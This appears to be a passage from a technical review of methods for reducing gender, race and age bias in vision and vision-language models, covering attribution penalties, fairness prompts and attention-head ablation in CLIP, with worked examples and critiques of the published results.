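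Hair breaks the assumption. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the shortcut is gender. The hair region contains the colour $c$, which the task needs, and also the length and style $\ell$, which say a lot about apparent gender. A mask multiplies the region by 1 or by 0:

$$1\cdot(c,\ell) = (c,\ell) \qquad\qquad 0\cdot(c,\ell) = (0,0)$$

The engineer wants $(c, 0)$, but neither choice gives it. A soft mask with a value of 0.5 weakens both features. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues has the same limitation because $A_{nd}$ marks pixels, and the same pixels carry both features.

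SegDebias neutralises the face and keeps the hair intact. Its gain on CelebA therefore suggests that the face had been misleading CLIP. The method does not remove hair length, which is visible from the outline alone. Comparing short-haired and long-haired men with the same hair colour would show how much of the remaining gap comes from length. Wu and Cai leave such entangled attributes to future work.

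An engineer could hide the length of a person's hair by keeping only a small patch of it, but the patch might still reveal styling or dye, and CLIP may not recognise it as hair. The same approach can't hide the colour of clothing, because even a small patch of pink scrubs is pink. To keep the garment but remove the cue, the engineer has to change the colour of the pixels or the model's response to that colour.

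## Training penalties and prompts that target sensitive features

A penalty on pixels can't separate hair colour from hair length, but the two may affect different numbers inside the model, so some engineers penalise those numbers instead. For models that follow instructions, an easier option is to prompt them to ignore gender and race. Either approach can improve one measure of bias while worsening another, and for penalties, part of the reason is arithmetic.

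### How feature gaps add up to a score gap

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, studied image classifiers without a language component. An encoder turns an image $x$ into $D$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_D$, the features, and a linear output layer adds them up with weights:

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k z_k + b$$

As in the white coat example, each feature contributes its weight times its value, $\phi_k = w_k z_k$. Because the last step is linear, these contributions add up exactly to the score minus the constant $b$, however complex the encoder is.

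Let $a$ be a group, such as women, and $y$ a true outcome, such as being a doctor. The score gap is the average score of female doctors minus the average score of all doctors:

$$\Delta_{a,y} = E[s \mid A=a, Y=y] - E[s \mid Y=y]$$

Each feature has a gap of its own, calculated from its contribution:

$$\delta_k = E[\phi_k \mid A=a, Y=y] - E[\phi_k \mid Y=y]$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and $b$ drops out because it is the same for everyone. This gives

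$$\Delta_{a,y} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \delta_k$$

The feature gaps keep their signs in this sum, so a positive one can offset a negative one. Özbulak and colleagues call the sum without signs, $\sum_k |\delta_k|$, the attribution disparity. It can never be smaller than the size of the score gap, but it can be much larger. The cancellation ratio measures how much of it the score gap hides:

$$C = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{a,y}|}{\sum_k |\delta_k|}$$

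A ratio of 0 means that all the feature gaps point the same way, and a ratio of 1 means that they cancel completely.

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* contains an earlier version of this reasoning. SHAP values are attributions that add up to a model's output, so group differences in these values add up to the group difference in the output.

The identity also applies to the last step of a VLM. When CLIP compares "doctor" with "nurse", the difference between the two similarities is a weighted sum of the numbers in the normalised image embedding. In a model like LLaVA, the raw score of a possible next token, such as "yes", is a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's final vector. A whole written answer can't be broken down this simply.

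### Two gaps that nearly cancel

Suppose a model has one feature for stethoscopes and one for hairstyle. Among photographs of doctors, the stethoscope feature raises the women's average "doctor" score by 0.8 relative to all doctors, and the hairstyle feature lowers it by 0.7.

| | Stethoscope gap | Hair gap | Score gap | Attribution disparity | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
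| Hair feature removed | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both gaps halved | +0.4 | −0.35 | +0.05 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Removing the hair feature raises the score gap from 0.1 to 0.8, even though an engineer has good reason to remove it because hair is irrelevant to being a doctor. If half of the doctors are men, their average score is now 0.8 below the overall average, so the two groups are 1.6 apart. The attribution disparity falls from 1.5 to 0.8, so an engineer who watched only that number would think the edit had worked.

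A penalty on the score gap alone has the opposite weakness. It could close the remaining gap of 0.1 by making the model react more strongly to hair, so that the hair gap becomes −0.8. The score gap would then be 0, but the attribution disparity would be 1.6. This balance is fragile because if the hair gap were half as large in another collection of photographs, the score gap there would be 0.4.

The last row of the table shows why Özbulak and colleagues use the cancellation ratio only as a diagnostic. Halving both gaps is an improvement, but it leaves the ratio unchanged.

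Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal decisions. If every female doctor scores 1, while half the male doctors score 3 and the other half score −1, both groups average 1. With a cut-off at 0, the model recognises all the women but only half the men as doctors.

The attribution disparity depends partly on how the encoder arranges its features. Rotating the features and the weights together leaves every score unchanged but changes the individual contributions. In the extreme case, a single feature contributes the whole score, so no opposing contributions cancel out.

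The model applies the same weights to everyone, so even a large attribution disparity between men and women comes from differences in their features. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since a disease, for example, might look different in men and women. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability*, decided against comparing attributions directly for a similar reason. Explanations naturally vary between people, and it takes expert knowledge to say which differences are unfair.

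### Penalising both gaps during training

Özbulak and colleagues add both gaps to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \lambda_{\text{attr}}\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}}{D}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the size of the score gap and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$ is the attribution disparity, each averaged over all combinations of group and true outcome. Dividing by $D$ keeps the attribution penalty from growing with the number of features. This loss requires a group label for every training image, but not the masks required by the spatial gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

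The experiments used the HAM10000 dataset to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and the Harvard-GF dataset to detect glaucoma from maps of the retina, with race as the sensitive attribute. Each model was a DINOv2 image encoder fine-tuned with one of three existing output penalties (MeanEodd, Fairret or DiffEodd), either alone or combined with the attribution penalty. Across all penalty strengths, data splits and random seeds, this produced 960 models.

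A stronger fairness penalty often reduces accuracy, so comparing models at only one penalty strength can be misleading. The researchers therefore compared whole families of models, using the method from *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025). One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. Hypervolume is the area that this front covers, measured from a reference point representing a very bad result.

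Here the reference point was a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an equalized odds gap of 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on sick and on healthy patients, so guessing gives 0.5. A model with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10 covers a rectangle of

$$(0.80 - 0.50) \times (1 - 0.10) = 0.27$$

A second model with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and a gap of 0.20 covers an area of 0.32 × 0.80 = 0.256. The two rectangles overlap in an area of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, so the hypervolume of the pair is 0.27 + 0.256 − 0.24 = 0.286. A third model with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 and a gap of 0.15 would not increase the hypervolume, because the first model dominates it. A larger hypervolume can mean that the front is closer to the ideal or that it offers a wider range of trade-offs (*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, 2025).

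The attribution penalty increased the hypervolume in all six comparisons. The researchers also looked for the smallest equalized odds gap in each family among models whose balanced accuracy was at most one point below the best result without any fairness penalty:

| Task | Output penalty | Hypervolume, output penalty only | Hypervolume, both penalties | Gap, output penalty only | Gap, both penalties |
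|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, gender | MeanEodd | 0.245 | 0.262 | 5.52 points | 4.20 points |
| Skin lesions, gender | Fairret | 0.250 | 0.254 | 5.90 points | 3.79 points |
| Skin lesions, gender | DiffEodd | 0.234 | 0.258 | 5.99 points | 3.67 points |
| Glaucoma, race | MeanEodd | 0.247 | 0.258 | 8.30 points | 6.09 points |
| Glaucoma, race | Fairret | 0.250 | 0.255 | 8.34 points | 7.17 points |
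| Glaucoma, race | DiffEodd | 0.253 | 0.259 | 7.20 points | 6.55 points |

The gaps were 9.0% to 38.7% smaller with both penalties, and balanced accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points. Attribution disparity fell by 42.5% to 82.0%. The cancellation ratios also fell, for example from 0.74 to 0.35 in the first row.

These gaps are probably smaller than an engineer would get in practice. The researchers chose each model and its cut-off by looking for the smallest gap on the test data, and the smallest of many noisy results is partly due to luck. They describe this analysis as a measure of what each family can attain, which is fair, but an engineer would have to choose a model before seeing the test results.

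The families also differed in size. Each output penalty alone had five settings, while each combination with the attribution penalty had 25, from pairing five strengths of each. A larger family has more chances to include a model with a small gap, and each extra model can increase the hypervolume but never reduce it. The 95% confidence intervals for the hypervolume gains were entirely above zero, but they came from resampling the images, which does not correct for the fivefold difference in the number of settings. Trying 25 strengths of the output penalty alone would show how much of the improvement comes from the attribution penalty.

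### Similar explanations, unequal outcomes

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) penalises a closely related quantity on tabular data. The method computes integrated gradients twice for each person, using as baselines the average man and the average woman who share that person's true outcome. The penalty grows with the difference between the two sets of attributions. In a linear model, a feature's two attributions differ by its weight times the difference between its two baseline values. This equals the difference between the groups' average contributions in the identity above, although Popoola and Sheppard rescale the attributions before comparing them.

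Their full method, FairX, combines this with a penalty on unequal outcomes. They compared it with ordinary training on four datasets. Their equalized odds gap adds the gap in true positives to the gap in false positives.

| Dataset | Equalized odds gap, ordinary | Equalized odds gap, FairX | Explanation disparity, ordinary | Explanation disparity, FairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.333 | 0.120 | 0.190 | 0.066 |
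| COMPAS | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.034 |
| Adult | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.054 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

Explanations became much more similar on every dataset, but outcomes barely changed on COMPAS and Adult. Across 140 models trained with seven methods, the measures of explanation similarity and outcomes correlated only weakly (r = 0.244), and within COMPAS and Adult they did not correlate positively.

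The large improvement on German Credit needs careful interpretation. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have no equalized odds gap and an F1 score of 0.82, close to FairX's 0.833. (The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.) A separate test on COMPAS is hard to reconcile with the table. The ordinary model's explanation disparity was 0.030 in that test, compared with 0.193 in the table, and the explanation penalty alone lowered it only to 0.028.

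### FAIR_XAI and a penalty that produced a constant answer

Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR_XAI*, tried both a penalty and a prompt with VLMs. The task was to decide whether a person was depressed. They used two small models, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters and Phi-3.5-Vision with 4.2 billion, and two datasets:

- E-DAIC has 275 semi-clinical interviews, with labels from a standard depression questionnaire. The results cover 56 of them, 17 with depression and 39 without.
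- AFAR-BSFT has 44 sessions in which 11 people talked to a well-being coach. Its labels come from the participants' own reports of their mood, so "depressed" is a looser description here.

For the penalty, the researchers used E-DAIC and built a small classifier on top of each VLM. The VLM turned the interview transcript into a vector, and two small networks did the same for measurements of the voice and face. The classifier combined the three vectors. During training, integrated gradients estimated how important each feature was. The penalty applied to features that were both important to the prediction and strongly correlated with a sensitive attribute such as gender:

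$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFA}}$$

CFA stands for "Counterfactual Fairness Algorithm". The VLM's weights stayed fixed, so the penalty could change only how the added parts used the VLM's output.

With both VLMs and at both strengths tested (λ = 0.1 and 0.5), the classifier labeled everyone "not depressed." Its accuracy was 0.696 (39 of 56), but it found none of the 17 people with depression. The equal opportunity gap was 0 because the classifier missed every depressed man and every depressed woman.

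Penalising attributions naturally risks this failure, because if the output is constant, all its integrated gradients are 0 and so is the penalty. Only the task loss discourages a constant output, and its effect may have been weak with so few interviews for training. Özbulak and colleagues avoided the problem by using larger datasets and a range of penalty strengths.

But the penalty may not be the only cause, because two of the classifiers without it also gave everyone the same answer. The voice-only classifier in the Phi-3.5-Vision experiments always answered "not depressed", and the face-only classifier in the Qwen2-VL experiments always answered "depressed". None of the Qwen2-VL classifiers without the penalty reached an accuracy of 0.696, so the constant answer would have looked like an improvement by accuracy alone.

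The gaps were also unstable across the seven unpenalised versions, which used different combinations of text, voice and face. Adding facial measurements to the text raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.153 to 0.418 with Qwen2-VL, but lowered it slightly with Phi-3.5-Vision, from 0.250 to 0.224. Compared with text alone, using all three kinds of input lowered the gap to 0.106 with Phi-3.5-Vision but doubled it to 0.306 with Qwen2-VL. Chiang and colleagues suggest that more kinds of input dilute the bias in the text, which fits these results for Phi-3.5-Vision but not for Qwen2-VL.

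Chiang and colleagues drew on the Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, which has the same abbreviation as their method but uses a different loss. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm pulls the internal representations of two groups together, once with the full input and once with the most important features masked. On a tabular dataset about repeat offending, it reduced the equal opportunity gap from 3.2 to 1.1 points while accuracy rose from 83% to 87%. The collapse in *FAIR_XAI* is therefore not evidence against the earlier algorithm.

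### Prompts that ask for grounded, unbiased reasoning

In the other experiment, Chiang and colleagues questioned the VLMs directly. Each prompt listed the person's demographic details, then selected voice and face measurements, then the task. In the new version, they asked the model to reason from the measurements before answering. They also told it to ignore gender and race, apply the same standard to everyone and correct any demographic assumption it noticed.

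These were the results on AFAR-BSFT:

| Measure | Qwen2-VL, before | Qwen2-VL, after | Phi-3.5-Vision, before | Phi-3.5-Vision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.585 | 0.529 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| Gender accuracy gap | 0.196 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.198 |
| Gender opportunity gap | 0.071 | 0.417 | 0.086 | 0.229 |
| Racial accuracy gap | 0.121 | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.017 |
| Racial opportunity gap | 0.056 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.000 |

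With Qwen2-VL, the gender accuracy gap narrowed, but both opportunity gaps and the racial accuracy gap widened sharply. With Phi-3.5-Vision, the racial gaps almost disappeared, but the gender gaps grew. Checking only one attribute, or only accuracy, could have made the prompt look successful for either model.

The paper reports gaps and ratios, not the numbers behind them, but with so few sessions the numbers follow from the published totals. They show how many of the sessions labelled "depressed" each model recognised:

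| Group | Qwen2-VL, before | Qwen2-VL, after | Phi-3.5-Vision, before | Phi-3.5-Vision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gender group | 13 of 14 | 1 of 12 | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Smaller gender group | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| White | 17 of 18 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Not white | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Before the new prompt, Qwen2-VL answered "depressed" for 39 of 41 sessions. It found nearly every depressed person in every group, so its opportunity gaps were small, but it barely distinguished between people. With the new prompt, it answered "depressed" for only 6 of 34 sessions. In the larger gender group, it recognised depression in only 1 of 12 depressed sessions but was right about all 10 of the others, for an accuracy of 50%. In the smaller group, it recognised half of the depressed sessions, and its accuracy was 58%. The accuracy gap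 therefore improved to 8 points, even though the model was much more likely to recognise depression in the smaller group.

The new racial gap may surprise readers because Qwen2-VL missed depression mostly in white participants. Chiang and colleagues suggest that asking for grounded explanations made the model rely more on biased associations. A simpler explanation is that the prompt changed how readily the model answered "depressed", and the few remaining positive answers were spread unevenly across racial groups.

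Phi-3.5-Vision's racial gap closed because the model recognised fewer of the depressed sessions with non-white participants. The number fell from 6 of 6 to 4 of 6, while it stayed at 12 of 18 for white participants. The researchers warn against the result because Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell below zero. However, kappa was only 0.047 beforehand, so the model was already barely better than chance.

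On E-DAIC, the prompt had little effect on Qwen2-VL, although Chiang and colleagues report that it produced perfect equal opportunity and severely reduced accuracy. The equal opportunity gap was already 0 without the prompt, because the model labelled 54 of the 56 people depressed. With the prompt, it labelled 55 depressed, and accuracy fell from 0.339 to 0.321, a difference of one person. The prompt had more effect on Phi-3.5-Vision, which found 14 of the 17 people with depression, up from 10, but wrongly labelled 15 others depressed, up from 4. Its accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.679, and its gender opportunity gap rose slightly, from 0.069 to 0.097.

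### How much the experiment can show

The AFAR-BSFT results come from very little data. Eleven people took part in the 44 sessions, or about four sessions per person, so the 12 sessions with non-white participants may come from only three people. Phi-3.5-Vision's racial gap closed because two answers changed. Chiang and colleagues call these results indicative rather than precise. Small groups leave a lot of uncertainty even when every session comes from a different person.

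The figures for Qwen2-VL also cover different sessions before and after the prompt change. They add up to 41 with the original prompt and 34 with the new one, while those for Phi-3.5-Vision add up to 41 with both. The paper does not explain the seven missing cases. The model may never have reached an answer in them, since the prompt asked it to reason first and the researchers limited its output to 150 tokens. If so, the comparison leaves out the sessions in which the prompt failed completely.

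The VLMs did not see anyone's face, either, because the researchers converted the measurements of faces and voices into text to give both models the same evidence. This makes the reasoning easier to study, but the experiment provides little information about cues in an image. It is also difficult to support the paper's explanation that gendered facial cues influenced Qwen2-VL, because the model received a list of numbers and, in the same prompt, the person's gender.

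An engineer who doesn't want a model to use a person's gender can leave it out of the prompt. Chiang and colleagues kept it in both versions of their prompt. They don't report swapping the gender word and running the prompt again, which would have shown directly whether the word affected the answer.

A demographic description can change a diagnosis. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) asked three larger VLMs to interpret medical images that were not attached. When asked about a skin mole, Claude Opus 4.7 always declined to give a diagnosis if the prompt didn't describe the patient. When the prompt began "I am a 65-year-old white man", it answered melanoma 94 times out of 100. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient in the test, and most often chose sarcoidosis for young Black patients when asked about a chest X-ray. Both diseases are more common in those groups, so the models may have been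 using medical statistics, stereotypes or both.

### Judging the model's explanations

Chiang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models explained their answers equally well for different groups. They labelled an explanation high-quality ($\hat q = 1$) if it relied on specific, valid measurements from the prompt. An explanation was low-quality if it invented evidence, used demographic details or contradicted the measurements. The difference between groups is

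$$\Delta\text{REF} = \left|P(\hat q = 1 \mid s = 0) - P(\hat q = 1 \mid s = 1)\right|$$

where $s$ is the group. The formula comes from Zhao and colleagues, who define quality differently. They remove the features that an attribution method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. The explanations with the largest changes count as high-quality. Their definition tests whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, while the one in *FAIR_XAI* tests whether the written reasoning sounds appropriate.

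With the new prompt, ΔREF between genders fell from 0.997 to 0.985 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.964 to 0.519 for Phi-3.5-Vision. The paper interprets this as fairer reasoning, but the published values are not good evidence for that. A value of 0.997 would mean that nearly every explanation was good for one gender and nearly every one was bad for the other. It is also impossible with 41 sessions, because one bad explanation in a group of 27 would lower the difference from 1 to 0.963, and no combination of whole sessions gives 0.997. The published values must therefore come from some other calculation.

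Even a correct score would describe only what the model wrote. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that VLMs, even those designed for reasoning, rarely mention subtle biases from an image in their written reasoning. In Vohra's experiment, Claude acknowledged in the text accompanying 62 of its 94 melanoma diagnoses that the image was missing. An auditor who read only the text would have counted those answers as refusals. *Bias in the Picture* (2025) tested VLMs on 1,343 pairs of news images and questions and concluded that answers more faithful to the image are not necessarily less biased.

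### Fairness prompts in other settings

Other studies also give little reason to rely on a fairness prompt. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write stories about images. Adding a reminder that "people should not be judged based on their race, gender, age" and other physical characteristics lowered the model's gender bias score only from 27.32 to 25.22.

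In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring decisions by large language models. Simple anti-bias prompts that had seemed to eliminate bias in earlier, controlled tests stopped working once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between demographic groups. A fairness instruction that works on a short test question may therefore fail in the longer prompts that companies use.

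## Switching off attention heads and layers

Because CLIP's image embedding is a sum of contributions from attention heads, an engineer can switch off a head that carries a sensitive cue by replacing its contribution $c$ with the average $\bar c$ over many images (mean ablation). If $t_d$ and $t_n$ are the embeddings of the "doctor" and "nurse" prompts, the margin by which "doctor" beats "nurse" changes by

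$$(\bar c - c)\cdot(t_d - t_n)$$

before CLIP rescales the embedding. Suppose a head adds −0.015 to this margin for a certain female doctor, +0.011 for a certain male doctor and −0.002 on average. Ablation then raises her margin by 0.013 and lowers his by 0.013. If her margin was −0.010, it becomes +0.003 and CLIP now calls her a doctor. If his was +0.005, it becomes −0.008 and CLIP now calls him a nurse.

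### Location heads and waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues tried this in 2023 on the Waterbirds dataset. They read the TextSpan labels of CLIP's heads, picked out by hand those that dealt with geography or types of places, and ablated them. These were the results for ViT-L/14:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
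| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points and overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%. As a control, the researchers ablated ten randomly chosen heads in each of five trials and reported the best result, a worst-group accuracy of 57.7%. A lucky random choice could therefore produce 10 of the 25 points. CLIP still used the background, since it did 22 points worse on landbirds over water than on landbirds over land, down from 47 points before the intervention.

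The method worked less well in other sizes of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5% in the smaller ViT-B/16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% in the larger ViT-H/14. Accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by 5.6 points in ViT-B/16 and 7.5 points in ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14 often misclassified waterbirds as landbirds even over water, and removing location heads can't correct that.

People choosing heads by hand may also disagree about which ones to switch off. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the procedure on ViT-L/14 and gained 17 points instead of 25, although their starting accuracy was slightly different. They also tested it on CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. The procedure reduced accuracy on that test in all three sizes of CLIP, for example from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L/14. CLIP had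 to choose among 1,000 classes there instead of two, so it may have needed some of the information in the heads that were switched off.

### Removing four gender heads

Yasser and colleagues applied the idea to gender and age. They removed ten classes from FACET that attracted many wrong predictions, such as "student" and "patient", which left 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. ViT-L/14 identified the occupation correctly in 64.30% of the photographs. It correctly identified 37.2% of the male doctors but only 13.4% of the female doctors, and it labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses.

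Their measure of bias is Cramér's V. For everyone in one occupation, it starts from a table with a row for each gender and a column for each predicted occupation. $O_{gk}$ is the number of people of gender $g$ whom the model assigns to occupation $k$, and $E_{gk}$ is the number one would expect if gender made no difference. With $N$ people, $G$ genders and $K$ predicted occupations,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{g}\sum_{k}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

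V is 0 if the predictions have the same distribution for both genders, and 1 if the two genders never receive the same prediction. The published percentages for doctors correspond to these counts:

| | Called doctor | Called nurse | Called something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67 | 71 | 42 | 180 |
| Women | 24 | 140 | 15 | 179 |

If gender made no difference, about 46 men and 45 women would be in the first column. The whole table gives $\chi^2 \approx 55.7$ and $V = \sqrt{55.7/359} \approx 0.39$. Yasser and colleagues report 0.399 because they did not merge the other occupations into one column.

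V doesn't show which gender the model favours or whether its predictions are correct. It is also rarely 0, because chance alone produces some differences. With 359 people spread over ten predicted occupations, an unbiased model would typically score around 0.16.

By this measure, 19 of the 42 occupations had statistically significant gender disparities. Yasser and colleagues selected four heads with their concept directions and compared removing them with removing random heads from the same layers:

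| Heads removed | Accuracy | Gender V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four selected heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads, average of ten draws | 64.16% | 0.381 |

Removing the selected heads reduced V by 5% and corrected a net total of about 107 photographs. It is unclear exactly what the overall V measures. Only nurses and doctors scored above 0.381, and the fifth-highest occupation scored 0.255, so the overall V can't be the plain average over the 19 occupations. It may instead compare gender with predicted occupation across all the photographs at once. In that case, even a perfect classifier would score above 0, because the dataset has, for example, 598 male craftsmen and 158 female ones.

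The results for individual occupations are easier to interpret. These are the ones for doctors, where "L23H4" means head 4 in layer 23, the last layer:

| Heads removed | V | Men called doctor | Women called doctor | Women called nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 38.3% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 36.7% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 37.8% | 16.2% | 73.7% |
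| L22H14 | 0.402 | 36.7% | 13.4% | 78.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

The equal opportunity gap fell from 23.8 to 8.7 points, and recognition of male doctors did not get worse. CLIP labeled 41 fewer female doctors as nurses and 29 more as doctors, so most of the changed labels became correct. But it still labeled more than half of the female doctors as nurses.

Nearly all of the improvement came from removing L23H4, which would not have been clear from the labels alone. When Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads of ViT-L/14, the top two sentences for L21H2 were "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", but removing it had little effect on the results for doctors. The top sentences for L22H14 were about silver, white, and light and shadow, and removing it did not help.

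Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, the largest loss of any occupation with a significant gender disparity. The selected heads had been pushing CLIP's predictions toward "nurse", which was wrong for the female doctors but right for nurses, so CLIP mistook more nurses for doctors once the heads were switched off. Before the edit, CLIP recognised 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male ones. Yasser and colleagues don't report these figures for the edited model, so the gap could have narrowed or widened.

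Among craftsmen, the edit reversed the gender gap. The share of women CLIP recognised rose from 31.6% to 41.1%, and the share of men fell from 41.5% to 38.6%. About 15 women gained a correct label and 17 men lost one. Accuracy improved for 11 of the 19 occupations, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a way to diagnose bias and say that it is insufficient for removing it.

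### Age heads and a head that served both attributes

The same procedure identified three age heads, but removing them changed the overall age V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age disparity was among guards, where CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young ones and 44.8% of the older ones. Removing the age heads left recognition of older guards at 44.8% and raised V for guards from 0.238 to 0.247. The dataset has only 29 older guards, of whom CLIP recognised 13 both before and after the removal, so this comparison could detect only a large improvement.

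L23H4 was also one of the three age heads, so removing the age heads lowered the gender V by 0.015, almost as much as the 0.019 from removing the gender heads. An engineer who measured only age bias would have concluded that the edit had almost no effect and missed the change in how CLIP treated men and women. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP may spread age information over many heads, but they don't rule out that their ranking works poorly for age.

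### Heads chosen on the test images

Yasser and colleagues tuned their thresholds on the evaluation images. They defend this by pointing out that they searched over thresholds, not individual heads. This is only a partial answer, because the thresholds determine which heads qualify.

They also cite the random control, which shows that removing four arbitrary heads from these layers would not have had the same effect. V fell by 0.019 when the selected heads were removed, more than nine times the standard deviation of the random draws (0.002). But the selected heads were the best result of a search over 2,400 pairs of thresholds, while the random result was an average of ten draws with no search. A fairer control would search random sets just as extensively and report the best one. That search would probably find a set that lowers V about as much, since L23H4 accounts for most of the effect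 and a random choice from the 16 heads in its layer has a one in 16 chance of picking it. If the draws could include the selected heads, there was a 52% chance that all ten would miss L23H4.

Switching off random heads also cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to new photographs. Testing that requires choosing the heads on one set of images and measuring bias on another. Yeo and colleagues did this with GenderBias-VL, a collection of artificially generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. They chose heads using 25 occupations and tested them on the other 152.

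To find the heads, they used images on which a cue favours the wrong answer, such as landbirds on water. A head with more influence on the model's errors than on its correct answers probably carries the misleading cue, and a head with the opposite pattern probably carries the class itself. Their full method ablates the first kind and amplifies useful features in the second, using descriptions of the classes from GPT-4o. The table shows the average gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points:

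| Edit | ViT-B/16, all | ViT-L/14, all | ViT-H/14, all | ViT-B/16, ten worst | ViT-L/14, ten worst | ViT-H/14, ten worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 12.9 | 15.2 | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Ablation only | 10.9 | 10.7 | 12.4 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Ablation and amplification | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both, on random heads | 12.2 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

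Ablation alone reduced the gap in occupations that were not used to choose the heads, which is better evidence than a result on the tuning images. Ablating the same heads also helped on a different dataset. Yeo and colleagues had CLIP retrieve real faces for prompts such as "A photo of a evil person" and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an even gender split. Ablation reduced the average share of the more common gender from roughly 68% to 59% in ViT-B/16, but only from about 68% to 65% in ViT-L/14.

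The last row of the table shows that the gap on the ten worst occupations can shrink even when an edit doesn't target the right heads. Editing random heads roughly halved it, a larger reduction than ablating the right heads without amplification. The researchers picked these occupations because the unedited model had its largest gaps on them, so almost any disturbance would tend to shrink those gaps. For example, the gap for lawyers would disappear if the model stopped recognising lawyers of either gender. The gender results don't include accuracy, but on Waterbirds the same random edit cut worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 from 44.5% to 15.2%.

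Yeo and colleagues also found that some heads linked the background to the type of bird on Waterbirds, and that CLIP could still identify the background fairly well without them. They found no such separate heads for gender. The heads that produced the stereotype were the same ones that carried gender, so ablating them also removes gender information that a caption may need.

### Edits that work at random heads

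Even in a careful comparison with random heads, the result may depend more on the edit than on which heads are edited. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied Alpaca-7B, a text-only language model with 1,024 attention heads. They used an existing method to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones, and added a "truthful" direction to the output of those heads. This improved the model's answers much more than the same edit to random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

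They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of training the whole model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough on their own, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true from false answers. The selected heads had originally done better because the simple edit suited them more.

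This objection applies most strongly to edits that add a signal, like the amplification step of Yeo and colleagues, because a head can pass on a new signal even if it never carried the old one. Ablation only removes what a head contributes, so a large effect does show that the head's output mattered to the answer. But mean ablation removes the head's other contributions along with any gender information, so the effect doesn't show that gender was the part that mattered.

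### Image and text modules in GLIP

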